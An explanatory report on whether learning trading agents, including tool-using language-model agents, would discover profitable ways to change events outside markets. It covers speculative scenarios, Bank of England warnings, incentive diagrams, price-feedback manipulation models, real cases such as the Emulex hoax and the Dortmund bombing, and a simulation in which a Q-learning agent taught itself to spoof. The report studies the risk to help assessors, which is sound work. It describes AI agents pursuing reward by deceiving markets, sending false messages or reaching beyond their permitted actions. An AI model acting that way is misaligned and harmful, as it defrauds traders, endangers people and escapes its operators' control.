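# When a learning trading agent would discover ways to influence events outside markets

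## What it means for a trading agent to influence events outside markets

A learning trading agent is a program that places trades and adjusts its behaviour to increase a measured reward, usually profit. The prices it trades at depend partly on other traders and partly on events outside the market, such as a board approving a merger, a newspaper printing a story, or a weather station recording the temperature that settles a contract. In principle, the agent could make money by changing one of these events instead of waiting for it. In this report, an outside route is the chain of cause and effect that runs from the agent's action, through an event outside the market, to the agent's profit. The agent discovers an outside route when it starts using the route because doing so is profitable, whether it found the route by trial and error or worked it out from what it already knew.

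Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, described an extreme case in a clip from Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold* that Fortune published in August 2016. He imagined a hedge fund that asks its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI might then "short consumer stocks, go long defense stocks, and start a war". It would bet that shares in companies that sell to households would fall and that shares in arms makers would rise, then cause the war that makes both bets pay off. Musk worried that the AI would pursue a goal its owners had chosen carelessly, not that it would develop a will of its own.

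A year later, at a meeting of American state governors, Musk said an AI could use fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases to influence events, according to GeekWire. In his example, an AI with a portfolio heavy in defence stocks routes a passenger jet over a conflict zone and sends the combatants an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. The scenario resembles the loss of a Malaysia Airlines jet over Ukraine in 2014. Musk added that he did not think anything of the kind had actually occurred.

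Neither version explains how the agent gets from its goal to its plan. The agent must hold positions that would gain value in a war. It must also be able to alter a flight plan and send a tip, which a program that can only submit orders to an exchange cannot do. The profit must arrive soon enough, and clearly enough, for the training process to link it to the tip. And since the agent could not learn to start wars through repeated trial and error, it would probably have to work out the plan from prior knowledge of airliners, air defences and share prices.

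### Predicting an event, moving a price, changing an event

Suppose a mining company will announce next month whether it will open a new copper mine. Its shares will jump if the mine is going ahead and drop if it isn't. One agent reads the drilling results and permit filings, concludes that the mine will go ahead, and buys shares. The agent has predicted the event but not influenced it, because the company would have made the same decision without the agent.

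Another agent buys so many shares that the price rises two per cent. Traders call this effect price impact, and the agent may learn to exploit it, for instance by misleading other traders about how much demand there is. Its trading does not change the board's decision about the mine. A third agent sells the shares short and sends the directors a forged geological report. If the board abandons the mine because of the report, the agent has changed the event and profits from that change.

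An assessor can distinguish prediction from influence by asking what else would have turned out differently if the agent had not acted. This is hard to determine from a trading record because both appear as a position before the event and a profit after it, so an assessor who sees only the trades cannot tell a well-informed short seller from a forger.

An agent can also change an event by trading, without forging anything. If it sells enough copper-mine shares, the directors may conclude from the falling price that informed investors doubt the project, and cancel it. This effect of a market price on decisions outside the market is called price feedback. It counts as an outside route because the agent's profit depended on the directors' decision, even though the agent only traded. Limiting an agent to trading therefore does not close off every outside route.

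A trading agent can influence an event without having discovered a way to do so. For example, a fund might sell for unrelated reasons and cause a project to be cancelled, but learn nothing from it. The fund has discovered this route only if the profit from cancelled projects sustains the selling, so that the selling would fade if that profit disappeared.

### How an agent learns from reward

Most machine learning in trading has been used to forecast rather than to act. Hall (2024) explains the difference in a footnote to *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech given as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The objective in supervised learning is usually to minimise the gap between a model's predictions and the true values, while in reinforcement learning it is usually to find the way of acting in an environment that earns the most reward.

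At each step, a reinforcement learner observes a state, such as the current price, its holdings and the last few trades, and picks an action, such as buying a hundred shares. The environment then returns a reward, here a profit or loss, and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning means changing the policy to bring in more reward over time.

Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so the agent tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a profit of £100 ten steps away counts for about £35 now.

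Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the agent's old estimate. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to its old estimate.

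Suppose an agent dumps shares in a calm market at a loss of 1, and the market becomes stressed. The agent's old estimate for dumping shares in a calm market was 2, and from earlier experience it values its best action in a stressed market at 10. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the step was worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the rule raises the estimate for dumping from 2 to 2.6. If the same thing keeps happening, the estimate climbs towards 8. If the agent values holding its shares in a calm market at 5, the estimate for dumping passes 5 on the seventh update. From then on, the agent prefers to dump shares when the market is calm, which makes the market stressed.

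The agent doesn't need to understand why this works. The rule doesn't depend on how the market went from calm to stressed, so an action that worked through a frightened lender or a government office would earn the same credit as one that worked through other traders' orders. But the agent updates the table only for actions it has taken, so Q-learners explore by occasionally trying an action other than the one with the highest number. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which can apply estimates from familiar states to similar new ones but still depends on the agent's experience. Hall assumed that firms would reduce exploration almost to zero after training.

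### Incentive and discovery

An agent has an incentive to influence an outside event when some available course of action that does so would bring more discounted reward than any that leaves the event alone. This incentive depends on the environment, the available actions and the reward, and it exists whether or not the agent has discovered how to influence the event. Discovery depends on the agent's history and knowledge. The values that the table's entries would reach after unlimited experience reflect the incentive, but the agent acts on their current values.

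An agent can have an incentive to do something and never discover it. In the invented case above, an agent that starts with an estimate of 2 for dumping and 5 for holding, and never explores, will keep holding its shares even though dumping them would earn more. An assessor who watched it for a year would see no destabilising trades and could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had no incentive to make any. Conversely, Musk makes a fair case that a pure portfolio maximiser would have an incentive to start a war, but he assumes that the agent would discover this strategy.

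### How a language-model agent differs

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to continue passages from an enormous amount of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions. A developer turns one into a trading agent by connecting it to tools such as a brokerage account and a web browser and stating a goal in words. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) uses "agentic AI" for systems that act autonomously towards specified goals by using tools, learning from feedback and adapting to a changing environment.

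The terms of reinforcement learning still apply loosely to a language-model agent. The state is the text in its context, and an action is the text it produces next, including commands to its tools. A Q-learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, but a language-model agent with an email account can write any email without anyone listing the options in advance.

A developer may use profit to shape such an agent through reinforcement learning, which changes the network so that it is more likely to produce text that led to profit. Or the developer may leave the network unchanged and put last month's results into its instructions, so the agent adapts only through what it reads. Hall mentioned this second method, in-context learning, as one way to make trading models more adaptable, but warned that it could make them adjust too sharply to new information.

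The larger difference is that a language model starts with knowledge a Q-learner lacks. A Q-learner begins with an empty table and has to experience every step in a chain of events before it can learn the value of the first. A language model's training text already includes accounts of arms makers' shares rising when wars break out and of false press releases moving prices. The model can combine the two into a plan without having tried either, so an event's rarity is much less of a barrier to discovery by inference than to discovery by trial and error. The agent might still not act on such a plan, because developers also train these models to refuse harmful actions.

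### The Bank of England's warnings

In his May 2024 speech at the University of Exeter, Hall applied the logic of reward to two imaginary trading agents. "Val" estimates what an asset is really worth and trades when the market price differs. "Flo" studies the other participants' constraints and habits and trades on what they are about to do. A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val. Hall argued that Flo would learn it can benefit from such shifts, and he asked why it would then not act to make them likelier or larger. At the extreme, he said, Flo would learn that instability offers the biggest profits and would amplify any shock that reached the market, yet show no sign of this on an ordinary day.

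This is convincing as an argument about incentive, and Hall pointed out that human traders already face the same temptation, which regulators address through rules on market abuse. But his question of why Flo would hold back has several possible answers. Flo may be too small to matter, may lose more by provoking a shift than it gains from one, or may never have tried the trades that would provoke it. Hall cited evidence for a related behaviour from a simulated market, where learning traders came to sustain nearly the profits of a cartel. His case for Flo's preference for instability was a thought experiment, and he said plainly that he was describing possible future agents, not anything he saw in the market at the time.

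In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee made a similar point in an official document. It warned that "models might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and might then act to make such events more likely. It gave this as an example of a broader claim that autonomous trading models might find weaknesses in other firms' strategies and exploit them in a way that sets off or enlarges price movements. In the same section, the Committee describes the kind of stress it has in mind, in which funds that trade with borrowed money have to sell at once and so drive prices down further.

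That is mainly an event inside the market, and the profit comes from other traders' forced sales. It is partly an outside event, because a period of stress can include a bank's decision to stop lending to a client, and the Bank noted that unstable markets can affect the availability and cost of funding for the wider economy. But the profit in its example depends only on market turmoil, and an agent could do everything the Bank described without sending a message or influencing a company's decisions.

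The Bank also presented its warning as a scenario, and cited no experiment in which a model had learned to cause stress. It said that autonomous AI-based trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. Trading firms and systematic hedge funds that used techniques such as neural networks mostly ran them as rules-based systems with a person involved. Some were experimenting with strategies that could run almost unattended, but these need far more good data than many markets supply, and their positions are hard for a risk manager to explain. Hall had cited a similar result from a Dutch regulator's survey, in which proprietary traders relied mainly on linear and logistic regression and gave their models features such as order-book balance and volatility, but no information about the underlying companies or economies.

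Adoption has grown since then, more in research and support than in trading itself. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. It expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. She worried that agents might respond alike to the same triggers and amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on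 simulations to find out which design features make agents herd.

In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many firms let an agent trade. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them, and linked this to cyber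 and operational risk. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee had examined what happens to markets when many agents react to similar information. These concerns are about how agents behave towards one another and towards markets, and do not address a single agent that profits by changing something outside markets.

### Three example agents

The answer depends heavily on the agent, and three hypothetical ones cover most of the range.

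| Agent | What it does | What it can do at each step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-book agent | Trades one stock, every second | Place and cancel orders | Profit after each second |
| Large-position agent | Sets a fund's holdings, every day | Buy and sell in amounts large enough to move prices | Change in the fund's value each day |
| Tool-using agent | Runs a portfolio as a language model with tools | Trade, browse the web, write messages, publish | Profit each month |

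The order-book agent is named after the exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. It observes only a single stock's orders and trades. It learns by reinforcement and gets a lot of experience, since a trading day of six and a half hours gives it 23,400 steps. In simulation, agents much like it have learned to spoof, which means placing orders they will cancel so that others misread supply or demand.

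The large-position agent also learns by reinforcement and only trades, but it makes only about 250 decisions a year, and its trades can move a share price enough for a company's directors to notice. The tool-using agent can write to those directors. Its operator scores it twelve times a year, which gives it very little to learn from by trial and error, but it starts with everything its language model learned in training.

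### The five questions

An assessor can ask five questions, in order, to judge whether a particular agent would discover a way to influence events outside markets. A clear no to any of the first three usually means it would not. A yes to either of the last two can be enough.

1. Does a profitable outside route exist? Some position that the agent can hold must gain from a change in an outside event, and must gain more than the change costs to bring about.
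2. Do the agent's actions reach the event? The agent may reach it directly, as with a message to a company, or through the price, as with sales that unsettle a board.
3. Does the reward credit the action? The profit has to arrive within the agent's horizon, meaning the stretch of time over which rewards still affect what it learns, and has to stand out enough from its other gains and losses for the learning process to tie it to the action that caused it.
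4. Would trial and error find the route? The agent has to try the right action, or the right series of actions, often enough to see it pay.
5. Does the agent know enough to infer the route? An agent that already knows how the event responds to its actions, and how the price responds to the event, can arrive at the plan without a single trial.

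## List the ways a trading position can gain from changing outside events

An agent's holdings determine which outside events it would profit from changing. A fund that has sold a mining company's shares short gains if the company abandons a promising mine, while a trader with a contract on tomorrow's temperature in Paris gains or loses depending on what one thermometer records. To find out whether an agent could profit by influencing outside events, an assessor has to identify the positions it could hold, the events each position depends on, and which of those events the agent could affect.

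### The path test

Causal influence diagrams, a method from research on AI incentives, make this search more systematic. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to represent an agent's situation. Arrows connect the agent's decision, its utility (here, profit) and whatever lies between them. An arrow from one item to another means the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. The diagram doesn't show how strong these effects are.

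The agent has an instrumental control incentive over an event X if its influence on X makes a difference to its profit. To make this exact, suppose the agent follows its best policy, but X alone turns out as it would have if the agent had taken some other action d. Write U for the profit under the best policy, and U(X_d) for the profit with X replaced in this way. The incentive exists if, given what the agent observes, the expected values differ for some d under every optimal policy:

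E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

An agent can therefore change X as a side effect of its best policy without having any incentive to control it.

Calculating these expectations would take a full model of the agent's surroundings, but Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone is enough to determine whether an instrumental control incentive over X is possible. The diagram admits the incentive, meaning that at least some choice of the numbers behind the arrows produces it, exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on from X to the utility. The assessor can therefore rule out the incentive if there is no such path, but otherwise still has to find out whether the real numbers produce it.

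Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The reward then no longer depends on how the user's opinions change. The trading equivalent would be to reward an agent for what its positions would have earned if it had influenced nothing, but that is hard to measure.

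An outside event counts as a route to profit only if the agent's decisions can affect it. A fund that owns shares in an umbrella maker would gain if it could make it rain, but its trades have no effect on the weather. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition of incentives for including events that the agent could not feasibly cause. The list of events that would make a position profitable is therefore much longer than the list of those the agent can influence.

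### One holding worked through

Suppose the large-position agent, which can only trade, is short the copper company from the previous section. It has borrowed shares and sold them, and must later buy the same number back to return them, so it profits if the price falls in between. An assessor can identify the events that affect the buyback price, then check which of them the agent's orders might influence.

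| Outside event | Does it affect the buy-back price? | Could the agent's orders affect it? | Incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board cancels the mine | Yes | Yes, if directors treat the share price as information | Yes |
| A bank refuses to finance the mine | Yes | Yes, if the bank watches the share price | Yes |
| The government refuses a permit | Yes | No plausible link | No |
| A new mine abroad lowers the price of copper | Yes | No plausible link | No |
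| The company drops down a magazine's ranking by market value | Barely, if at all | Yes | No |

The answers depend on the agent as well as the position. If this agent could also write letters, it could reach the permit office, and the third row would change.

For some contracts, the assessor has to be precise about what determines the payout. A contract on the temperature in Paris settles on a published reading from a named station, and that reading depends on the condition of the instrument as well as the weather. An assessor who considers only the weather will wrongly conclude that nobody can influence the payout.

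Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot compare the strength of different incentives, that it requires the causal relationships to be known, and that relationships that change over time are hard to express in diagrams of this kind. The second limit is the most serious for an assessor, because a missing arrow produces false reassurance. Someone who overlooked the bank in the table would not check whether the agent could profit from frightening it.

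Even a correct diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not that the agent will discover the route.

### A route that needs only orders

The row about the board is an example of price feedback, which *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) analyses in a mathematical model. The investment that the managers cancel would have added value on average, so cancelling it lowers the firm's value, and a trader who has sold its shares short can buy them back for less.

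Suppose a share trades at 100, of which 10 is the value of a project the firm is about to start. A trader sells short, pushing the price steadily down to 96 and receiving 98 per share on average. If nothing else happens, buying the shares back pushes the price up to 100 again, so the trader also pays 98 on average and earns nothing.

Now suppose the managers see the price at 96, conclude that somebody knows something bad about the project, and cancel it. The share is now worth 90, and the price drops to that level. The trader's buying back pushes it from 90 to 94, so the trader pays 92 on average and earns 6 a share before costs. Price impact alone earned nothing because the trader's own buying reversed it, but the loss of the project remains after the trading stops.

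The trader loses money if the firm announces that it is going ahead, because the price returns to 100 before the trader has bought anything back. Buying then pushes the price from 100 to 104, so the trader pays an average of 102 and loses 4 a share. If the managers cancel with probability p, the expected profit per share is 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, so the trade is worth making only if the chance of cancellation exceeds 40%. For a project worth 5 a share, the chance would have to exceed 80%, and for one worth less than 4, the trade would lose money even if cancellation were certain. Share-borrowing fees raise these thresholds.

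In the same example, the formal definition measures how much the trader gains from influencing the managers' decision. The trader earns 6 a share when the managers cancel. If the trader made the same trades but they didn't affect the decision, the firm would go ahead with the project and the trader would lose 4 a share. The influence is therefore worth 10 a share, which equals the value of the project.

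### Why sensible managers would respond

The example assumes that managers react to the price. In Goldstein and Guembel's model, they have good reason to, even though they know a trader might be misleading them. The project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the managers have no private information about which. A speculator learns which it is with probability α and otherwise knows nothing. The speculator trades in two rounds alongside others who buy and sell at random. A dealer called the market maker sees only the total of their orders and sets the price equal to the firm's expected value. The managers then decide whether to invest.

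Heavy selling could come from a speculator with bad news or from one with no news at all. If the speculator is informed often enough, cancelling is the managers' best response to both. Let V be the project's average value and D the distance of the good and bad outcomes from that average. Goldstein and Guembel show that an equilibrium with manipulation exists whenever

α > 2V / (V + D)

If a project will either gain 30 or lose 20, then V is 5 and D is 25, and the speculator needs to be informed only a third of the time. If it will either gain 40 or lose 10, V rises to 15 and the speculator needs to be informed three-quarters of the time. So the most exposed firms are those with a marginal, very uncertain project about which traders probably know something the managers don't. Goldstein and Guembel expect the effect to be particularly strong where a firm depends on outside finance, because a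 bank can also learn from the share price.

An uninformed speculator who sells in both rounds still fails most of the time. In two-thirds of cases the random orders do not hide the opening sale, the price falls at once and there is nothing left to gain. In two-ninths of cases the opening sale stays hidden and the next one gives the speculator away. The managers then cancel, and the speculator keeps the full price p₁ received for the opening sale, counting only the project's part of the share price. In the remaining ninth both sales stay hidden, the firm invests, and the speculator gains only p₁ − V. The expected profit is therefore

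⅓(p₁ − V) + (2/9)V

The left-hand term would be there even if the speculator changed nothing. The price p₁ includes a premium for the chance that trading will reveal information that helps the firm choose well, and the speculator, who knows there is no such information, sells at that price. Only (2/9)V comes from the cancelled investment, and it equals the amount by which the speculator's selling lowers the firm's expected value. An assessor who found an agent profiting from such trades would have to separate the two parts, because the premium is not a gain from changing outside events.

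### Why the trick fails for buyers

A trader who did the reverse, buying shares until the firm started a project it would otherwise have refused, would lose money. Suppose the project would lose 10 a share and the firm plans to reject it. The trader pushes the price from 100 to 104, paying 102 on average, and the managers take the rise as encouragement and invest. The share is now worth 90. Selling pushes the price from 90 to 86, so the trader receives 88 on average and loses 14 a share.

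A manager who acts on a misleading share price may invest too much or too little, and either mistake lowers the firm's value. Only someone with a short position gains from that. A trader who buys shares can influence the firm as successfully as a short seller, but Goldstein and Guembel prove that in their model an uninformed speculator can never profit from opening with a purchase. A fund that already owns the company's shares has a similar problem, because the damage reduces the value of its holding.

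This result depends on how the price affects the firm. Goldstein and Guembel describe a model by Khanna and Sonti in which purchases raise the firm's value when conditions are good, so a trader who already owns shares may buy more to make the holding worth more. In another model, by Attari, Banerjee and Noe, a falling price prompts shareholders to improve the company, so selling short would be a mistake. An assessor has to know how a particular board or lender responds to price changes before deciding which positions could profit.

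Goldstein and Guembel also find that not every trader can use the route. When they add traders who are never informed, there is an equilibrium in which those traders stay out of the market, because they would sometimes lose money by selling just as a better-informed trader was buying. In this model, an agent that trades only on past prices is therefore a poor candidate for using the route, and one run by a fund known for its research is a better one. The model has only one such speculator, so it gives little guidance about markets with many.

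A firm can also make the route less profitable by having its managers commit to investing after moderate selling and cancelling only after very heavy selling. An uninformed short seller may then be left with a short position in a firm that goes ahead with the investment. Goldstein and Guembel suggest that a pay contract could create this commitment, though it would also lead to some bad investments.

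### How strongly firms respond to prices

Goldstein and Guembel cite three empirical studies, published between 2004 and 2007, to support the idea that managers learn from share prices when deciding what to invest in. These are by Durnev, Morck and Yeung, by Luo, and by Chen, Goldstein and Jiang. They cite Baker, Stein and Wurgler for the alternative channel, in which a low share price makes it harder for a firm to raise money. They also cite a 2002 finding by Desai and colleagues that heavily shorted shares are more likely to be delisted for reasons other than a merger or acquisition.

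The delisting evidence is the weakest. Short sellers look for companies in trouble, so their targets would be delisted more often even if short selling had no effect on them. Goldstein and Guembel claim only that the pattern is consistent with their model. The studies of investment are more relevant, but Goldstein and Guembel give no effect sizes for any of this work, so their citations support a causal link from the share price to the firm's decision but not an estimate of its size.

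Even a reliable average would not settle a particular case, because most large price moves happen when something has changed, and managers who respond may be responding to the news rather than the price. The assessor needs to estimate the chance that a fall caused by one trader, with no news behind it, would reverse one particular decision. In the worked example, a four per cent fall would need a more than 40% chance of reversing the decision. Probably few boards would abandon a project they liked over a fall of that size, so this route is most plausible where the decision was already close, or where a lender's terms depend on the share price.

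### Routes that people have used

A trader can change an event more directly through messages, instruments or physical objects than through a share price. People have done this for profit, or are suspected of it, sometimes with only a small trading position.

In August 2000, 23-year-old Mark Jakob was losing money on a short position in Emulex, a Californian technology company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000) alleged that he had sold 3,000 shares short at about $80 and was facing a loss of more than $97,000 after the price rose above $113. He then had a false press release issued in the company's name, announcing an accounting investigation, the chief executive's resignation and a loss in place of a reported profit. After news organisations repeated it, the price fell from $103.94 to $43 in 16 minutes. The exchange halted trading, the company exposed the hoax, and the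 shares closed at $105.75. The SEC sued Jakob within a week.

Jakob allegedly made about $54,000 by closing his short position just before the halt. He made far more, about $186,000, by buying shares minutes later and selling them after the recovery. This second profit would be impossible in Goldstein and Guembel's model, where the firm actually loses value and a buyer loses money as a result. The false story changed what newspapers published but not Emulex's business, so the price fell and then recovered. For less than a day, a trader who knew the story was false could profit from both moves.

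The man behind the Emulex hoax pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud and received 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). In the civil case, a judge ordered him to hand over about $353,000, made up of his gains, the losses he had avoided and interest (SEC 2001). With a further penalty of $102,642, the hoax cost him more than it had brought in. An assessor should include such costs only if they would reduce the agent's reward, and a fine that the agent's owner pays a year later may not.

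The attack on the Borussia Dortmund football team was far more serious and involved an even smaller stake. In April 2017 a man bought put options on the club's shares, then set off bombs beside the team's bus, injuring a player. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls, and the buyer can lose no more than they paid for it. German prosecutors said he bought 15,000 of them with a consumer loan on the day of the attack, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. They said the options cost about €26,000 and that he hoped to gain half a million, according to World Soccer Talk's *German sentenced to 14 years for Dortmund football team bus bomb* (2018).

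At those figures, the options would have broken even on average if the attack had about a one in twenty chance of success. The calculation leaves out prison and the lives of the people on the bus, as would any reward that consists only of trading profit. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports that the man admitted building and setting off the bombs but denied meaning to hurt anyone, and that a court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder.

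A suspected case from April 2026 involved a temperature reading. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Its contracts on the day's highest temperature in Paris depended on a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On two evenings that month, the recorded temperature jumped and then fell back, and each jump set that day's maximum. On 15 April, the reading rose from 16.1°C to 22.2°C in half an hour and was back at 16.1°C half an hour later, according to French weather service data cited by Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*.

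Users who had bet on the unexpected readings won about $14,000 and $20,000 (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, 2026). The weather service filed a complaint about tampering and police opened an investigation, but at the time nobody had confirmed the cause. No neighbouring station recorded a similar jump (Ta Nea, *Polymarket*, 2026). The lack of a similar jump nearby and the timing of the bets make interference a reasonable suspicion, but they don't prove it or show that the winners were responsible.

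If someone did interfere, they only had to disturb one instrument, because the contract paid solely on its reading. People had staked nearly $1.4 million on Paris's maximum temperature over the two days, so a large sum depended on an instrument that took relatively little effort to disturb. Ta Nea reports that Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport on 19 April without reversing the payouts. Critics objected that the contract still relied on a single data provider. In the diagram, the switch replaced one reading with another but left the path from a sensor to the payout in place. A contract based on the median of several stations would be harder to influence, since no single sensor could move the result far.

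Kennedy and colleagues also mention an earlier CNN investigation of a Polymarket trader who made nearly a million dollars by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action against Iran. The case raised suspicions that the trader had inside information, which would mean the trader predicted the events rather than influenced them.

### Sorting routes by what they require

Goldstein and Guembel use Allen and Gale's classification of market manipulation. In trade-based manipulation, the trader only buys and sells. Information-based manipulation works through rumours or false statements, and action-based manipulation works through acts that directly change an asset's value. When judging an agent, it helps to divide action-based manipulation further, because a program may be able to log in to a computer system but cannot handle physical objects itself. The classification below is based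 on what the agent would need to change the event, besides the position that profits from it.

| Requirement | How the event changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Large trades move a price, and someone outside the market acts on it | A board cancels a project after its shares fall |
| Communication | A message changes what someone believes, decides or publishes | The false Emulex press release |
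| Access to systems | Someone alters a record, instruction or automated process | Musk's imagined rerouting of an airliner |
| Physical action | Someone changes an object or harms a person | The Dortmund attack; the suspected interference in Paris |

The legal name of an offence is a poor guide to which agents could commit it. In its complaint about the Paris case, the French weather service described the offence as tampering with an automated data-processing system, but the suspected interference happened at the sensor itself and would have required somebody to be at the airport. Changing the temperature in a database would have produced the same payout, but the agent would have needed access to the database instead.

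Capital is the only requirement that every trading agent meets to some degree, but it is often the most expensive to rely on. In the worked example, the trader has to move the whole company's share price before anyone responds. Jakob's short position was worth about $240,000 when he opened it, and the company temporarily lost $2.2 billion in market value. The message caused that loss, which his trades could not have done, so an agent too small to move a price by trading may still be able to profit by influencing outside events if it can communicate.

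An agent that lacks one requirement can sometimes use another to make up for it. For example, an agent without a body could use money and an email account to hire someone to visit a building. An agent could also influence events through honest communication. A shareholder could sell a company's shares short, then send its board a sound argument for cancelling a mine. The letter is still an outside route if the shareholder sends it to profit from the trade. An assessor who lists only crimes will miss routes like this, which may also be the ones a well-behaved agent is least likely to refuse.

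The list should cover positions the agent could open as well as those it holds. Jakob already had his position when he turned to the press release, whereas the Dortmund attacker bought his options to profit from the attack. An agent that chooses its own holdings can do either, so a ban on influencing companies it currently owns would not stop it from planning to influence an event and opening a position to profit from it. The assessor should start with positions whose value depends heavily on one decision, one reading or one person. A fund with equal stakes in 500 companies gains or loses only 0.02% when one of them moves by ten per cent, which is rarely enough to justify the effort of influencing that company. If the same fund can buy options on a single company or a contract on a single thermometer, it has many more ways to profit from influencing outside events than its usual holdings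 suggest.

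## Check which routes the agent's actions can reach

A trading agent may be able to affect an outside event even if none of its permitted actions could do so alone. A single order for a hundred shares usually won't alter a board's decision or an official reading, but an agent can take thousands of actions in a row, other people and programs react to them, and a large fund can trade with billions of pounds. A developer who checks each permitted action separately, such as buying, selling or cancelling an order, can therefore miss ways the agent could influence the event.

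An agent's reach is the set of events whose probability it can change through some sequence of permitted actions. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. An event X is within reach if there is a policy π, using only permitted actions, for which

P(X | π) ≠ P(X | π₀)

The developer chooses the agent's permitted actions and can read them in the program's code. Which routes those actions can reach also depends on who else is watching the market and how they respond, which nobody can learn from the code.

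A small limit on each action can still allow a large total over a day. If the order-book agent can sell at most 100 shares per step, it can still sell 2.34 million in a trading day of 23,400 steps. For a small company, that could be a large part of all the shares in circulation.

### Adding passive orders and cancellation

Spoofing shows how ordinary actions can combine into a harmful one. A spoofer who wants to sell shares first places large orders to buy them, slightly below the current price. Traders who watch the order book take these orders as a sign of demand and bid the price up. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. Honest traders also buy, sell and cancel, so an observer can identify spoofing only from the sequence of actions.

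*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) provides the cleanest test of what happens when an agent gets more actions. Byrd simulated a market with 500 "zero-intelligence" traders that placed random orders around a private valuation, and 500 value traders that bought when the price was below their own valuation and sold when it was above. Ten faster traders used the order book to predict short-term price moves. He then added a Q-learning agent.

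The agent's reward was the dollar gain or loss each time it closed a position, less a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange. The reward had no term for spoofing. Byrd ran ten experiments for each version of the agent, with ten simulated market days of training and ten of testing. He measured spoofing with a neural network he had trained to recognise a spoofer's sequences of twenty actions. The network's output, or activation, runs from 0 to 1.

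One version of the agent could only buy a fixed quantity at the available price, sell what it held, or wait. It earned about $405 a day in testing and lost money on only 5% of days. The detector's activation was almost exactly zero. Byrd then let the agent place, refresh and cancel buy orders below the current price. He set the size of these passive orders himself, trying six different values.

| Agent's actions | Passive order size (shares) | Agent's mean daily profit | Mean daily loss of an order-book trader |
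|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, sell, wait | None | $405 | $1,776 |
| All six | 750 | $23,644 | $118,565 |
| All six | 1,000 | $100,450 | $293,520 |
| All six | 1,250 | $119,480 | $499,619 |
| All six | 1,500 | $120,997 | $546,697 |
| All six | 2,000 | $96,195 | $614,292 |
| All six | 2,500 | $61,764 | $756,587 |

The last column leaves out the fastest order-book trader, whose results Byrd reported separately. Mean detector activation across the six sizes was 0.755, compared with 0.842 for Byrd's hand-written spoofing policy. The agent had learned a strategy very like spoofing because spoofing was profitable.

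The agent's own profit is a poor measure of the disturbance it caused. With the largest orders, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day, and the agent gained less than 1% of that. Almost all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, who had just kept trading. A risk manager watching for suspiciously high profits would have worried less about this version than about the one with 1,500-share orders.

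Doubling the number of actions also makes it impossible in practice to check every sequence. Three actions can form about 3.5 billion different sequences of twenty, and six can form about a million times as many. An assessor therefore has to look for combinations that would be profitable. The agent can't try every sequence either, which affects how easily it finds a route by trial and error.

### How much the designer supplied

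To spoof, Byrd's agent only had to discover the right sequence of a few well-chosen actions. Byrd had already written a spoofing policy with the same six actions and confirmed that it made money. The agent could place more buy orders when it already held shares, which an honest buyer in this market had no need to do. It also observed whether the market had moved since it placed an unfilled order, which a spoofer needs to know to keep a false order close to the price without having it filled.

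The market also contained order-book traders that the agent could exploit, and they followed the same rule however much they lost. Real firms would probably change their programs or stop trading. In the simulated market of *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman likewise distinguish traders who use the order book to predict prices from zero-intelligence traders, who ignore it. Spoofing can directly mislead only the first kind. If Byrd had left out his ten order-book traders, the agent would have had the same permitted actions but much less effect on the market.

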